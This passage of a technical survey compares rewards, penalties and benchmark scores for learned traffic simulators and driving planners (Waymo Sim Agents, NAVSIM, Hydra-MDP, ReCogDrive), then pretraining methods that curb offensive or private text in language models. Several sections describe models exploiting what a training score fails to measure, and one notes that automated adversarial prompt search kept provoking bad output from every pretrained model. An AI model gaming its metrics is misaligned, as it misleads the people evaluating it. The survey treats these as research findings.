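If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. The smooth variant leaves the collision penalty unchanged but increases the other two gradually. The off-road penalty starts when the car comes within 0.5 m of the edge, and the braking penalty starts at 2 m/s². After trying values from 0 to 5,000, the researchers chose R = 2,000 for the binary variant and R = 1,000 for the smooth one. Under the smooth variant, a car 0.2 m inside the edge loses 500 points, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² loses 250. These penalties can't be compared with the rewards in the GAIL example, because RAIL uses a type of discriminator whose scores have no fixed scale.

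If the penalties apply at every simulation step, as the formula suggests, two seconds of hard braking incur the same total penalty as one second of contact with another car. A brief scrape can then incur a smaller penalty than a long emergency stop.

The researchers trained on 15 minutes of the Highway 101 recordings and tested on the next 30, with each policy controlling 100 cars for 20 seconds. Both variants had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than PS-GAIL. They also stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds, the smooth variant more so than the binary one. The number of lane changes and the time gap between cars were also closer to human driving, although no penalty applied to either. The paper charts these results for the best of three trained policies per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

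Here the penalties improved safety, fidelity and realism together, whereas RTR lost a little fidelity in exchange for safety. This is probably because PS-GAIL made far more mistakes than people do, so removing some of them made its traffic more humanlike. Not every penalty would have this effect. People sometimes brake hard, and the earlier single-car GAIL policy already did so too rarely, so a braking penalty would have made it less realistic.

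### How the Waymo benchmark scores realism

Studies of simulated traffic once measured realism in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. In 2023 Waymo set up a public competition with a common score, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. An entrant's simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

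For each road user, a program makes a histogram of the simulated values of a measure such as speed. It then looks up the probability that the histogram gives to each value in the recording. If 10% of the simulated speeds fall in the same range as the recorded speed at some moment, that moment's likelihood is 0.1. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the average back to a number between 0 and 1:

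m = exp(average of ln p(recorded value))

The overall realism score is a weighted average of the measures. Waymo updates the measures and weights each year. The original rules gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of the other measures. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* lists the weights for 2025.

| Measure | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2025 |
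|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning rate and its change | 0.09 each | 0.05 each |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Running a red light | – | 0.05 |

Collisions and road departures now make up half the score, up from just over a third. The weights set how much each term counts, as λ does in a training objective.

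The histograms pool all moments of a run, so a simulated car can brake a second later than the recorded one without losing points. Pooling also lowers the highest possible score. Even 32 exact copies of the recording scored only 0.722 in 2023, because a car's histogram spreads over several ranges when it changes speed. The score also rewards variety; with one prediction model, 32 varied runs scored 11% higher than 32 copies of the most likely run.

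### Why zero collisions need not score best

For collisions, the program only checks whether a road user touched another at any point in the eight seconds, so a graze counts as much as a head-on crash. If a car collides in 2 of 32 simulated runs, the likelihood is 30/32, or 0.94, when the car did not collide in the recording, and 2/32, or 0.06, when it did. A simulator that never produces collisions gets nearly 1 in the first case and nearly 0 in the second.

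Recorded collisions are rare, so fewer simulated collisions nearly always improve the collision score. They don't always improve the overall score, because a simulator can avoid collisions by doing things people don't do. For example, in a scene where the human drivers committed no infractions, a simulator that keeps every car parked gets almost full marks for collisions, road departures and red lights, which are worth 0.55 in total. But it gets almost nothing for the speed of any car that moved in the recording. The best simulators in 2025 scored about 0.786 overall.

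In the first competition, two entries explicitly searched for futures without collisions. Their collision scores were 0.57 and 0.86, and their overall scores were 0.53 and 0.61. The winner, which trained in closed loop, scored higher on both measures, with 0.89 for collisions and 0.65 overall.

Montali and colleagues also object to the goal of eliminating collisions, because real traffic includes distracted drivers, near misses and some collisions, and a realistic simulator should produce them too. The entrant's software also controls the car that represents the self-driving car, though through a separate policy. Discarding every run with a collision can therefore hide that car's mistakes as well as those of the simulated drivers.

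### Two discriminators instead of one

In *DecompGAIL*, Guo and colleagues address a weakness of adversarial imitation in traffic, where a simulated driver can receive a low score for something it did not cause. PS-GAIL's discriminator receives the whole neighbourhood as input. If two nearby cars collide, it gives a low score even to a driver who is behaving normally, because human recordings rarely contain such a crash. The number of pairs of neighbours grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours, and in the tests the scores became lower and more erratic as more neighbours were added to the input.

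DecompGAIL splits the discriminator in two. One part judges scene realism from a car's path and the map. The other judges interaction realism from the paths of the car and one neighbour at a time, so a crash between two other cars can't affect the score. The reward is

r = −ln(1 − S) − Σ w · ln(1 − I)

where S is the scene score, I is the interaction score for one neighbour, and the sum runs over all neighbours. The weight w shrinks with distance. It is 3.7 for a neighbour 2.5 m away and 0.18 for one 10 m away, if the paper's distances are in metres. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, which discourages it from improving its own driving at their expense.

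Guo and colleagues started from a cloned policy and compared versions of the method on 880 of the benchmark's scenes:

| Training | Overall realism | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| Cloning, then PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| Cloning, then DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

The ordinary discriminator made the cloned policy worse, while the split discriminator improved it and halved its gap to a perfect collision score. Without its interaction part, DecompGAIL's collision score was 0.9573, below that of cloning alone. Without the scene part, the score for the group of measures that includes road departures and red lights fell from 0.8948 to 0.8795. Each part therefore seems to work as designed. On road departures, DecompGAIL scored only slightly higher than PS-GAIL, at 0.9529 compared with 0.9464.

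The paper also shows two runs in which the trained policy failed. In one, a car drifts across the road boundary, and its scene score drops very low while it is outside. In the other, a car hits its neighbour, and the pair's interaction score drops similarly. The discriminator correctly marked both events as implausible, but its scores affect the policy only during training, not when the trained policy drives. A simulator could keep the discriminator running and discard such paths, as TrafficSim did with its collision loss.

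When Guo and colleagues accessed the public leaderboard on 24 September 2025, DecompGAIL ranked first with a score of 0.7864. The closest of its 32 runs was on average 1.42 m from the recording, slightly farther than the 1.39 m for SMART, the cloned model whose design it uses. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to training that matches the overall distribution of driving instead of individual paths.

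### Training on the score itself

Some developers use the benchmark's realism score as the reward instead of a learned discriminator. Two systems trained this way, SMART-R1 and RLFTSim, build on SMART, a model with seven million parameters. At each step, SMART picks every road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model picks the next word.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* presents SMART-R1. After cloning, the model trains in closed loop on its own runs. To keep these runs close to the recording, the program chooses, from the model's most likely movements, the one nearest to what the human did. Reinforcement learning then makes the model's choices more likely if the realism score is above 0.77, roughly the model's average, and less likely if it is below. A final round of supervised training brings the model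 back towards the recordings.

This reward gives one score to a whole set of runs, so it does not show which runs were good. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by removing each run in turn and scoring the remaining ones. A run's reward is the average of these scores minus the score without that run. For example, if a simulated car collides in one of four runs and the recorded car did not collide, the collision score is 1 when the colliding run is removed and 2/3 when any other run is removed. The average is 0.75, so the colliding run gets 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and the others get about +0.08 each.

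If the recorded car did collide, the signs are reversed and the colliding run gets +0.25. This reward discourages collisions only because they are rare in the recordings, whereas the penalties in RAIL and RTR treat collisions as bad in themselves.

Ahmadi and colleagues chose this reward over closeness to the recorded path, which Peng and colleagues had used, because the recording can be a poor guide once a simulated driver leaves that path.

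The SMART-R1 paper gives separate scores for its own models and an early RLFTSim entry. The kinematic score is the average of the scores for speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate.

| Model | Collision | Off-road | Kinematic | Overall realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, cloning | 0.9693 | 0.9501 | 0.4854 | 0.7814 |
| SMART, closed-loop supervised training | 0.9702 | 0.9524 | 0.4931 | 0.7846 |
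| SMART-R1 | 0.9709 | 0.9554 | 0.4944 | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim, early 2025 entry | 0.9755 | 0.9512 | 0.4893 | 0.7844 |

SMART-R1 improved on the supervised model in all three categories. After weighting, the off-road score accounts for about 60% of the overall gain of 0.0012, the kinematic scores for 20% and the collision score for 15%. By contrast, about half of RLFTSim's gain over the cloned SMART model came from the collision score and less than a tenth from the off-road score. Neither system gave up human-like movement for safety, at least as the benchmark measures it.

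These gains are tiny. A later RLFTSim entry reached 0.7857, and only 0.0018 separated first from fifth place on the September leaderboard. SMART's larger improvement came from closed-loop supervised training, which added 0.0032 without any reward. TrafficSim and Peng and colleagues' model showed the same pattern. On a small validation set, three standard reinforcement learning algorithms lowered the supervised model's score from 0.7734 to between 0.761 and 0.770, while SMART-R1's own method raised it to 0.7740. The paper does not report repeated training runs, so chance could explain this 0.0006 gain.

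A system can also improve its safety scores without a reward. TrajTok, another system on the leaderboard, uses rules to build its vocabulary of movements. Its collision score of 0.9742 and off-road score of 0.9555 were both slightly higher than SMART-R1's, but its kinematic score was lower, at 0.4887. The SMART-R1 paper attributes the lower kinematic score to the rules, which it argues make the movements less human-like.

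Training on the score also weakens it as evidence of realism, because a simulator can raise its score by exploiting what the score doesn't measure, such as when a driver brakes. DecompGAIL's high score is better evidence in this respect because its reward came from a discriminator, although its developers used the benchmark to choose their settings. For SMART-R1, the best available check is displacement error, which isn't part of the score. On the validation set, the closest run averaged 1.40 m from the recording before reinforcement learning and 1.42 m after.

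## Planners trained on rule-based driving scores

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim train simulated drivers on a benchmark's realism score. Developers train planners similarly on the NAVSIM score, which rewards safe progress rather than resemblance to human driving. VAD and SilentWAM compute a penalty on the single path the network has planned and use the penalty's gradient to adjust that path. A planner trained on a driving score instead works with many candidate paths for each scene. A simulator drives each candidate and scores it on collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. The planner then learns to predict these scores or to produce paths that score highly.

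Training needs no gradient from the simulator, as with BC-SAC's reward, so a score can be a simple yes or no. The candidate paths include many labelled examples of crashing or mounting the kerb, whereas a recording shows only one good path through a scene.

### How NAVSIM marks a path

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes the test. The planner receives camera images, laser-scanner data, the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. It plans the next four seconds once. A controller then follows the plan in a simple simulation seen from above, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

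score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover.
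- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if the car would at any moment soon hit something by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C, comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

Three candidates for the narrow street with the parked car show how the marks combine:

| Candidate | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with room to spare | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 11.5/12 = 0.96 |
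| Waits behind the parked car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Passes with two wheels on the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 × 12/12 = 0 |

The third candidate makes the most progress and gets full marks for every term in the bracket, but it goes off-road, which multiplies its whole score by zero. The score is zero whether one corner of the car is 5 cm over the edge or the whole car is on the pavement, whereas SilentWAM's penalty grows with how far the car is over the edge.

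Unlike most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, this score gives a crash a lower value than standing still. But it still rewards taking more risk than any sensible driver would accept. If a planner is unsure whether it can get past, trying maximises its expected score unless the chance of a zero exceeds 39%, because (1 − 0.39) × 0.96 is about 0.58, the score for standing still.

The benchmark averages the scores of its test scenes, which number 12,146 according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026). The paper also notes that multiplying the average marks does not give the average score, because marks are multiplied within each scene before the scores are averaged.

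### Hydra-MDP: human and rule-based teachers

In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the planner that won the first NAVSIM competition, which had 143 teams. They sampled 700,000 four-second paths from nuPlan's recordings, grouped similar ones and kept 8,192 representative paths. The planner chooses from these same paths in every scene, so the researchers could simulate each path in every training scene in advance. With NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples, that comes to about 840 million simulations.

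The network learns from two kinds of target. The first comes from human driving. Each candidate trajectory gets a target probability that falls with its squared distance from the recorded path, and the probabilities add up to one. The second is the simulator's rule-based scores, and the network learns to predict each score separately. If a candidate leaves the road but the network predicts with probability S that it stays on, the loss is −ln(1 − S), which is 2.3 for S = 0.9 and 0.1 for S = 0.1. The simulator computes the scores from the true map and the labelled positions of other road users, but the network has to predict them from sensor data.

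Training therefore teaches the network to recognise bad paths without pushing any path away from danger. The trade-off between imitation and rules comes when the car drives. The planner takes the candidate with the lowest value of

−[w₁ ln S_imit + w₂ ln S_NC + w₃ ln S_DAC + w₄ ln(5·S_TTC + 2·S_C + 5·S_EP)]

where each S is a prediction. The logarithms preserve the veto, since the cost grows without limit as the predicted chance of staying on the road approaches zero. A search over weights favoured values of 0.01 to 0.1 for imitation and 0.1 to 1 for collisions and road departures. With w₁ = 0.05 and w₃ = 0.5, a candidate that is ten times less likely under the human teacher loses about as much as one whose predicted chance of staying on the road is 79% instead of 100%.

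The ablation adds the parts one at a time. All figures are percentages.

| Version | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teacher only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Plus teachers for collision, road, time to collision and comfort | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
| Plus tuned selection weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Plus a teacher for progress | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |

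The first four rule-based teachers together added 2.1 points. Tuning the weights added 2.7, mostly by keeping more paths on the road. The network had apparently already learned to recognise many off-road paths, but the selection rule still chose them before the tuning. The progress teacher added 0.8, which could be chance, since three training runs of TransFuser, a standard imitation planner, differed by up to 1.1 points (83.3 to 84.4) in *NAVSIM*'s own tests.

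Li and colleagues did not test removing only the collision teacher or only the road teacher, so their separate contributions are unknown. They also did not train a version without the human teacher. Replacing the separate rule-based teachers with one for the overall score lowered the result to 80.2, slightly below imitation alone. They attribute this to the irregular distribution of the overall score. Another likely reason is that a zero does not distinguish a path that hit a cyclist from one that clipped a kerb.

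A simpler alternative is to leave training unchanged and check an imitation planner's candidate paths against the objects and road that it detects. With a smaller list of 4,096 paths, this raised the score from 79.7 to 79.9, while the rule-based teachers raised it to 82.6. Larger image networks and a combination of three models later raised Hydra-MDP's score to 91.0, so scale contributed about as much as all the changes tested in the ablation together.

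### ReCogDrive: the score as a reward

A fixed list limits the planner to paths that are on it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, generate new paths instead and use the NAVSIM score as a reward. They first train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, on 3.1 million questions and answers about driving. A diffusion planner then learns by imitation to turn the model's internal representation into a path. In the last stage, the planner generates a group of paths for each scene, the simulator scores them, and reinforcement learning favours those that beat the group's average:

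advantage = (path's score − group mean) / group standard deviation

With the scores from the earlier table, a group of two wide passes, one wait and one pass on the pavement has a mean score of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.39. Each wide pass gets an advantage of +0.85, the wait gets −0.11 and the pass on the pavement gets −1.59.

The team adds a behaviour-cloning loss with weight λ to stop the planner from degrading as it explores. The planner copies paths from a reference policy, presumably the planner saved after imitation learning, rather than from the human recordings. The loss therefore resembles the limits other systems place on how far a planner can depart from a frozen policy.

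| Training | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| Reward, λ = 0.001 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| Reward, λ = 0.01 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| Reward, λ = 0.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

With the smallest cloning weight, training lowered the score it was meant to maximise, because the planner collided more often and made less progress. Li and colleagues call this a collapse, though the planner stayed on the road more often than before. The largest weight kept the planner too close to its behaviour before training.

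At the best weight, reward training cut the share of plans that left the road from 4.9% to 2.2% and increased progress, but it did not reduce collisions. The overall gain of 2.8 points seems reasonably robust, because changing how strongly training discounts the early, noisy steps of diffusion gave scores from 88.5 to 89.6, all above imitation. No experiment varied the reward, so the contributions of the off-road veto and the progress term are unclear.

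### AXE: candidates, a filter and closed-loop training

NAVSIM has the car plan only once and scores that plan, so reward training never exposes ReCogDrive to the later consequences of its own errors. *AXE*, a competition entry from the Korean university KAIST, adds that exposure. Like Hydra-MDP, it starts with a set of candidate plans, in this case 8,192 clustered from recorded driving. The team added mirror images of the rare turns and lane changes. The planner can't make tight U-turns or turns in several stages because the candidates don't include them.

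To label the candidates, the team simulated each one with a copy of the controller used in the competition's simulator and scored it on collisions, road departures and progress. The progress score is zero if the car ends up more than 4 m to the side of the human's path, so this rule-based score also slightly rewards imitation. The planner multiplies its predictions of the three scores, adds an imitation score, and keeps the best 256 candidates for a second, closer comparison. The imitation score has a weight of only 0.02 in that comparison, so it mainly matters when the candidates' other scores are nearly equal.

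Before the second comparison, a filter checks each candidate against the road and objects the network has detected. A candidate fails if a corner of the car lands where the predicted chance of drivable road is below 60%, or if the car overlaps a detected object within the first second. The filter doubles the size of pedestrians and cyclists as a safety margin. Failed candidates return to the list when fewer than 256 pass, so the filter is not a strict constraint. It also cannot rule out collisions with objects the network has missed.

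The second phase takes place in AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA that reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions and renders the camera views from wherever the car goes. The reward at each half-second step is

r = (route completion × alignment with the route) − corridor penalty − T

The corridor penalty applies when the car is 1 to 4 m off to the side. T is 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, which ends the run. A penalty two seconds ahead keeps 82% of its value, compared with 8% in BC-SAC, so training can attribute a crash to a much earlier decision.

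This reward can be negative while the car is driving, so it may encourage early crashes. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* addressed this problem with an adaptive offset. In AXE, the penalty for differing from the frozen imitation policy may prevent it.

*AXE* contains no ablation or driving results, so it is unknown how much any of this helped. It describes 1,761 scenes for reward training and 441 for validation, but its first training stage ran on 2,202 scenes, the sum of the two. The team apparently trained on the validation scenes too, so a score on them would be weak evidence of how the planner handles new scenes.

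### Judged by the score they trained on

Hydra-MDP and ReCogDrive train on the same scores that NAVSIM uses to rank them. The test scenes are separate, so the planners cannot memorise the answers, but like SMART-R1, they can exploit whatever the score doesn't measure.

The human driver's result shows one weakness of the score. The human paths score 94.8, with 100% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, 99.9% for comfort and 87.5% for progress. Almost all the lost points come from progress, since (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.948. People lose them because they drive less far in four seconds than PDM-Closed could. A planner that matched PDM-Closed's progress everywhere but left the road in one scene in twenty would score up to 95.0, higher than the human.

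The perfect human safety marks also result from how the benchmark selects scenes. It discards any scene in which the human path scores below 0.8, partly to remove labelling errors. Failing any of the three safety marks lowers the score to 0.58 or less, so those scenes are always removed. Without this filter, the human score is 91.

Other weaknesses appeared once planners scored well. In *Hydra-MDP++*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their planner broke traffic rules, strayed from the lane centre and changed its plan from one moment to the next, which could make the car weave. The original scores did not measure any of these faults. The team added teachers for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans, and NAVSIM's second version adopted similar scores.

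*NAVSIM* reports that its rule-based driving score agreed better with results from nuPlan's closed-loop simulator than a displacement-based score did, for every type of planner tested. Some agreement is to be expected, because nuPlan scores planners on similar criteria. The only planners in the test designed to maximise the score were variants of PDM-Closed, so the test doesn't show whether the agreement would hold for planners trained to maximise it. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high score does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommends testing in simulators such as CARLA as well.

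The second version makes the test harder by adding a second stage. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) place the car at several positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, render the camera views from each position and have the planner plan again. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores, with the most weight on positions closest to where the first plan ended. Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop results rose from 0.83 with one stage to 0.89 with two.

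This test shows the distribution shift that the first version missed. A camera-only variant of TransFuser scored 61.0 on views rendered from the human's position and 44.2 on views rendered from the displaced positions. Its recognition of the scene hardly changed, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain the drop.

In a leaderboard from March 2026, this imitation planner scored 25.1 overall. NavFormer, which selects paths with Hydra-MDP's method, scored 34.1 and stayed on the road more often in both stages, but its successive plans were less consistent, scoring 61% and 48% compared with the imitation planner's 79% and 76%. The two planners also use different cameras and networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule-based teachers.

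ZTRS, a planner that learns from scores without imitation, scored 48.1. It stayed on the road in 97.5% of first-stage scenes but made the least progress of the eleven planners. BC-SAC's network behaved similarly when it trained on the reward alone.

These results still come from an extended form of the same score. Closed-loop tests are less familiar to the planners, and the *LaWanle* study found a large gap between planned and completed turns in such tests. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tests whether favouring good open-loop paths helps in closed loop. It trained a predictor of open-loop path quality and used it to guide the imitation-only version of ReCogDrive through 280 safety-critical scenarios. The success rate rose from 29.4% to 31.1%. With another planner, Alpamayo 1.5, the same approach reduced road departures and increased progress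 but slightly increased collisions. The benefit that carried over was small, and the experiment did not include ReCogDrive's reward-trained version.

The same feature can also help much more in one kind of test than in the other. *DriveMind* (2026) presents a planner that keeps track of several interpretations of a scene. This feature raised its NAVSIM score from 78.2 to 81.0, still below TransFuser's 84.0, but brought much larger gains on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The paper attributes the difference to early misreadings, which matter more when they affect the situations the car faces next.

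Closed-loop scores can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure mostly reflected how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. Training a planner on that measure would reward it for staying stopped.

### Excusing what the human also did

NAVSIM's second version gives zero marks for running a red light or driving well into oncoming traffic's side of the road. On a narrow street, though, a driver may have to cross into the opposite lane to get past a parked car, and a strict mark would reduce the score for this sensible manoeuvre to zero. Cao and colleagues therefore ignore a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. They give such manoeuvres as one reason and labelling errors as another. *PlanWAM* (2026) spells out the rule, which applies to every mark m:

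filtered mark = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(planner) otherwise

The rule ignores how serious the human's or the planner's violation was. If the human's brief detour into the opposite lane scored zero, a planner that stays in that lane for all four seconds gets full marks for direction, though it can still lose marks for collisions there. The direction mark can also be one half, which the rule does not excuse, so a planner that exactly copies a human's half-mark manoeuvre still gets only half marks.

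Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since people do not always drive safely. The filter also affects comparisons between papers. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores from before and after a correction to the filter. Cao and colleagues discourage self-reported results on unofficial versions of the test.

When a rule and a demonstration conflict, RTR's limit favours the rule, while this filter favours the demonstration. *AXE* avoids the conflict in part of its training data by removing clips in which the human leaves the labelled road. Excusing a violation is safer in a test than in training, because if Hydra-MDP trained on filtered scores, all 8,192 candidate trajectories would get full marks for staying on the road in any scene where the human drove onto the pavement.

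## Unwanted behaviour inside the demonstrations: evidence from language models

Most of the penalties so far use quantities a program can calculate from positions and a map, such as the overlap between two cars. This works even when the recorded drivers break rules, as some in TrafficSim's data did. But no formula can identify an insult in a page of text, or a manoeuvre meant to intimidate another driver. A discriminator like GAIL's would not help, because it rewards whatever is common in the recordings, including insults.

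Language models offer the most direct evidence on this problem. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. This is behaviour cloning with writers as the experts, so a model that copies abusive writers will produce abuse. Researchers can train several small models on the same text and change only the remedy for unwanted behaviour. Few of the driving studies made this kind of comparison.

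### Lowering the probability of a listed word

The usual loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded token, so training raises that probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

L = −ln p(recorded token) − α · Σ ln(1 − p(c))

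The sum runs over a list of unwanted tokens c, and α is the weight of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 2.30, while one with a probability of 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.11. The penalty therefore acts mostly on unwanted tokens to which the model assigns a high probability.

In ChauffeurNet, the imitation loss overrode an equally weighted collision loss whenever the example to copy was a crash. The shape of the unlikelihood term would have given the two losses equal influence if it had been used as the collision loss. If B is the predicted probability that the policy's car covers a given pixel of the parked car, the total loss for that pixel would be −ln(1 − B) − ln B, which is smallest when B is 0.5.

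Welleck and colleagues used the method to reduce repetition. They had a model trained on Wikipedia articles without the method continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

A program can list the unwanted words here without human labels. The first version lists every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. This rule is crude because people often reuse words, and 49% of the words in the human text had appeared within the previous 128 words. In the second version, the model continues a passage by itself, and the penalty applies to the words in repeated phrases. Like TrafficSim's collision penalty, this version penalises the mistakes the model currently makes.

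| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity | Next word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 44.2% | 25.64 | 39.5% |
| Penalty on recorded text | 28.3% | 26.91 | 39.0% |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 | 39.9% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 | 39.5% |

Perplexity measures prediction quality, and lower is better. A value of 25.64 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 26 equally likely words. The penalty on recorded text raised perplexity by 5%. The penalty on the model's own text removed more repetition without raising perplexity, after only 1,500 training updates.

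Human raters preferred text from the model with both penalties to text from the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons. When the ordinary model picked at random among its more likely words, which requires no retraining, crowdworkers preferred the penalised model only 59% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. A small group of experts still preferred the penalised model 83% of the time.

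Human text contains almost none of this repetition, so the experiment shows that a penalty can correct a model's own errors. It does not test whether a penalty can stop a model from copying bad text.

### Filtering, penalising, weighting and labelling

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran that test. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. The models had to avoid offensive language, personal information such as names and email addresses, or breaches of the style guide for the programming language Python. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text. For offensive language it was a learned classifier, for personal information a mixture of fixed patterns and a name recogniser, and for code a style checker. The researchers compared these remedies:

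- Filtering discards documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest to make up the same amount of training.
- Unlikelihood training applies the usual loss to acceptable sentences and −α · ln(1 − p) to every token of the bad ones.
- Reward weighting multiplies the usual loss by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β sets how much the score matters. A variant first subtracts the score that the model expected.
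- Labelling, which the paper calls conditional training, puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence and then trains as usual. When people use the model, its text starts with the good marker.

Korbak and colleagues measured capability by calculating how far each model's predictions diverged from those of a much larger model, either GPT-3 or its programming counterpart, Codex.

| Remedy | Reduction in unwanted text | Effect on capability |
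|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Largest for offensive language and personal information, second for code style | On the Pareto frontier in all three tasks |
| Filtering | Largest for code style, second in the other two | Largest loss of any method for personal information and code style |
| Unlikelihood | Large for offensive language, slight in the other two | Very low accuracy on a reading test after the offensive-language task |
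| Reward weighting, both variants | Slight | Significant loss |

Labelling cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a reduction of 92%, and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on the reading test. This is probably because the model still learns grammar and facts from the bad text, but learns to produce such text only after the bad marker. Labelling did less well on programming problems. Only filtering matched ordinary training there, and only when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem.

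The poor result for reward weighting follows from its formula. For offensive language, the reward R is the negative of the estimated probability that a sentence is offensive. If β is 1, a sentence with an estimated probability of 1 still gets a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37, so the model keeps learning to write it, but more slowly. ChauffeurNet's reduced weight on artificial crashes has the same limitation, which imitation dropout addresses.

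The timing of the labels also mattered. For personal information, labelling throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013. Training normally and then introducing labels for the second half gave 0.0018, and introducing them for the last tenth gave 0.0023.

These scores come from the same programs that marked the training text, so a model could have learned to produce bad text that the programs miss, much as a planner can exploit gaps in the NAVSIM score. None of the remedies withstood deliberate attack either. The researchers used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad output, and every model's output was still getting worse after ten rounds. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method for offensive language and the least robust for personal information.

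### Withholding the loss

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that labelling bad text still trains a model to write it, and an attacker may later get the model to do so. They tested masking, which keeps a toxic sentence as context for the text that follows but applies no loss to the sentence's tokens. The model therefore learns how people reply to an insult without being trained to write one.

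The researchers took an open model with about a billion parameters near the end of its pretraining. For its last 4 billion tokens, they replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that the model's original toxicity filter had rejected. A model that never received these posts produced the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Models trained on the posts with masking or unlikelihood training recognised toxicity better than a model trained on them in the ordinary way, and produced far less toxic text.

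In a second experiment, the model learned facts about fictional authors while the researchers discouraged it from writing their names.

| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Usual loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Masking suppressed the names almost as well as an explicit penalty, although its loss doesn't penalize them. This is partly because a model's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of acceptable words lowers that of the rest. Masking only works this way where the training text contains acceptable alternatives. If every recorded continuation of a phrase is toxic, the model learns nothing from masking about how to continue it, while the unlikelihood term still makes the toxic words less likely.

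Unlikelihood training, however, does more damage than masking when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a harmless word follows a certain phrase in 50 of 100 texts, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 of those uses. Under the usual loss, the best prediction for the word's probability is 0.50. Masking drops the 10 flagged uses, which leaves 40 out of 90, or 0.44. Unlikelihood with α = 1 counts them against the word, which gives 40 out of 100, or 0.40. If the word always followed the phrase and the classifier flagged a fifth of its uses, masking would leave the probability at 1, but unlikelihood would lower it to 0.8.

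The measurements fit this account. On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.14 with masking, 17.19 when the researchers left out the toxic sentences, and 17.91 with unlikelihood. They had already restricted the unlikelihood term to sentences that the classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic, because applying it to less certain ones made the model slightly worse. None of the methods affected prediction on general text.

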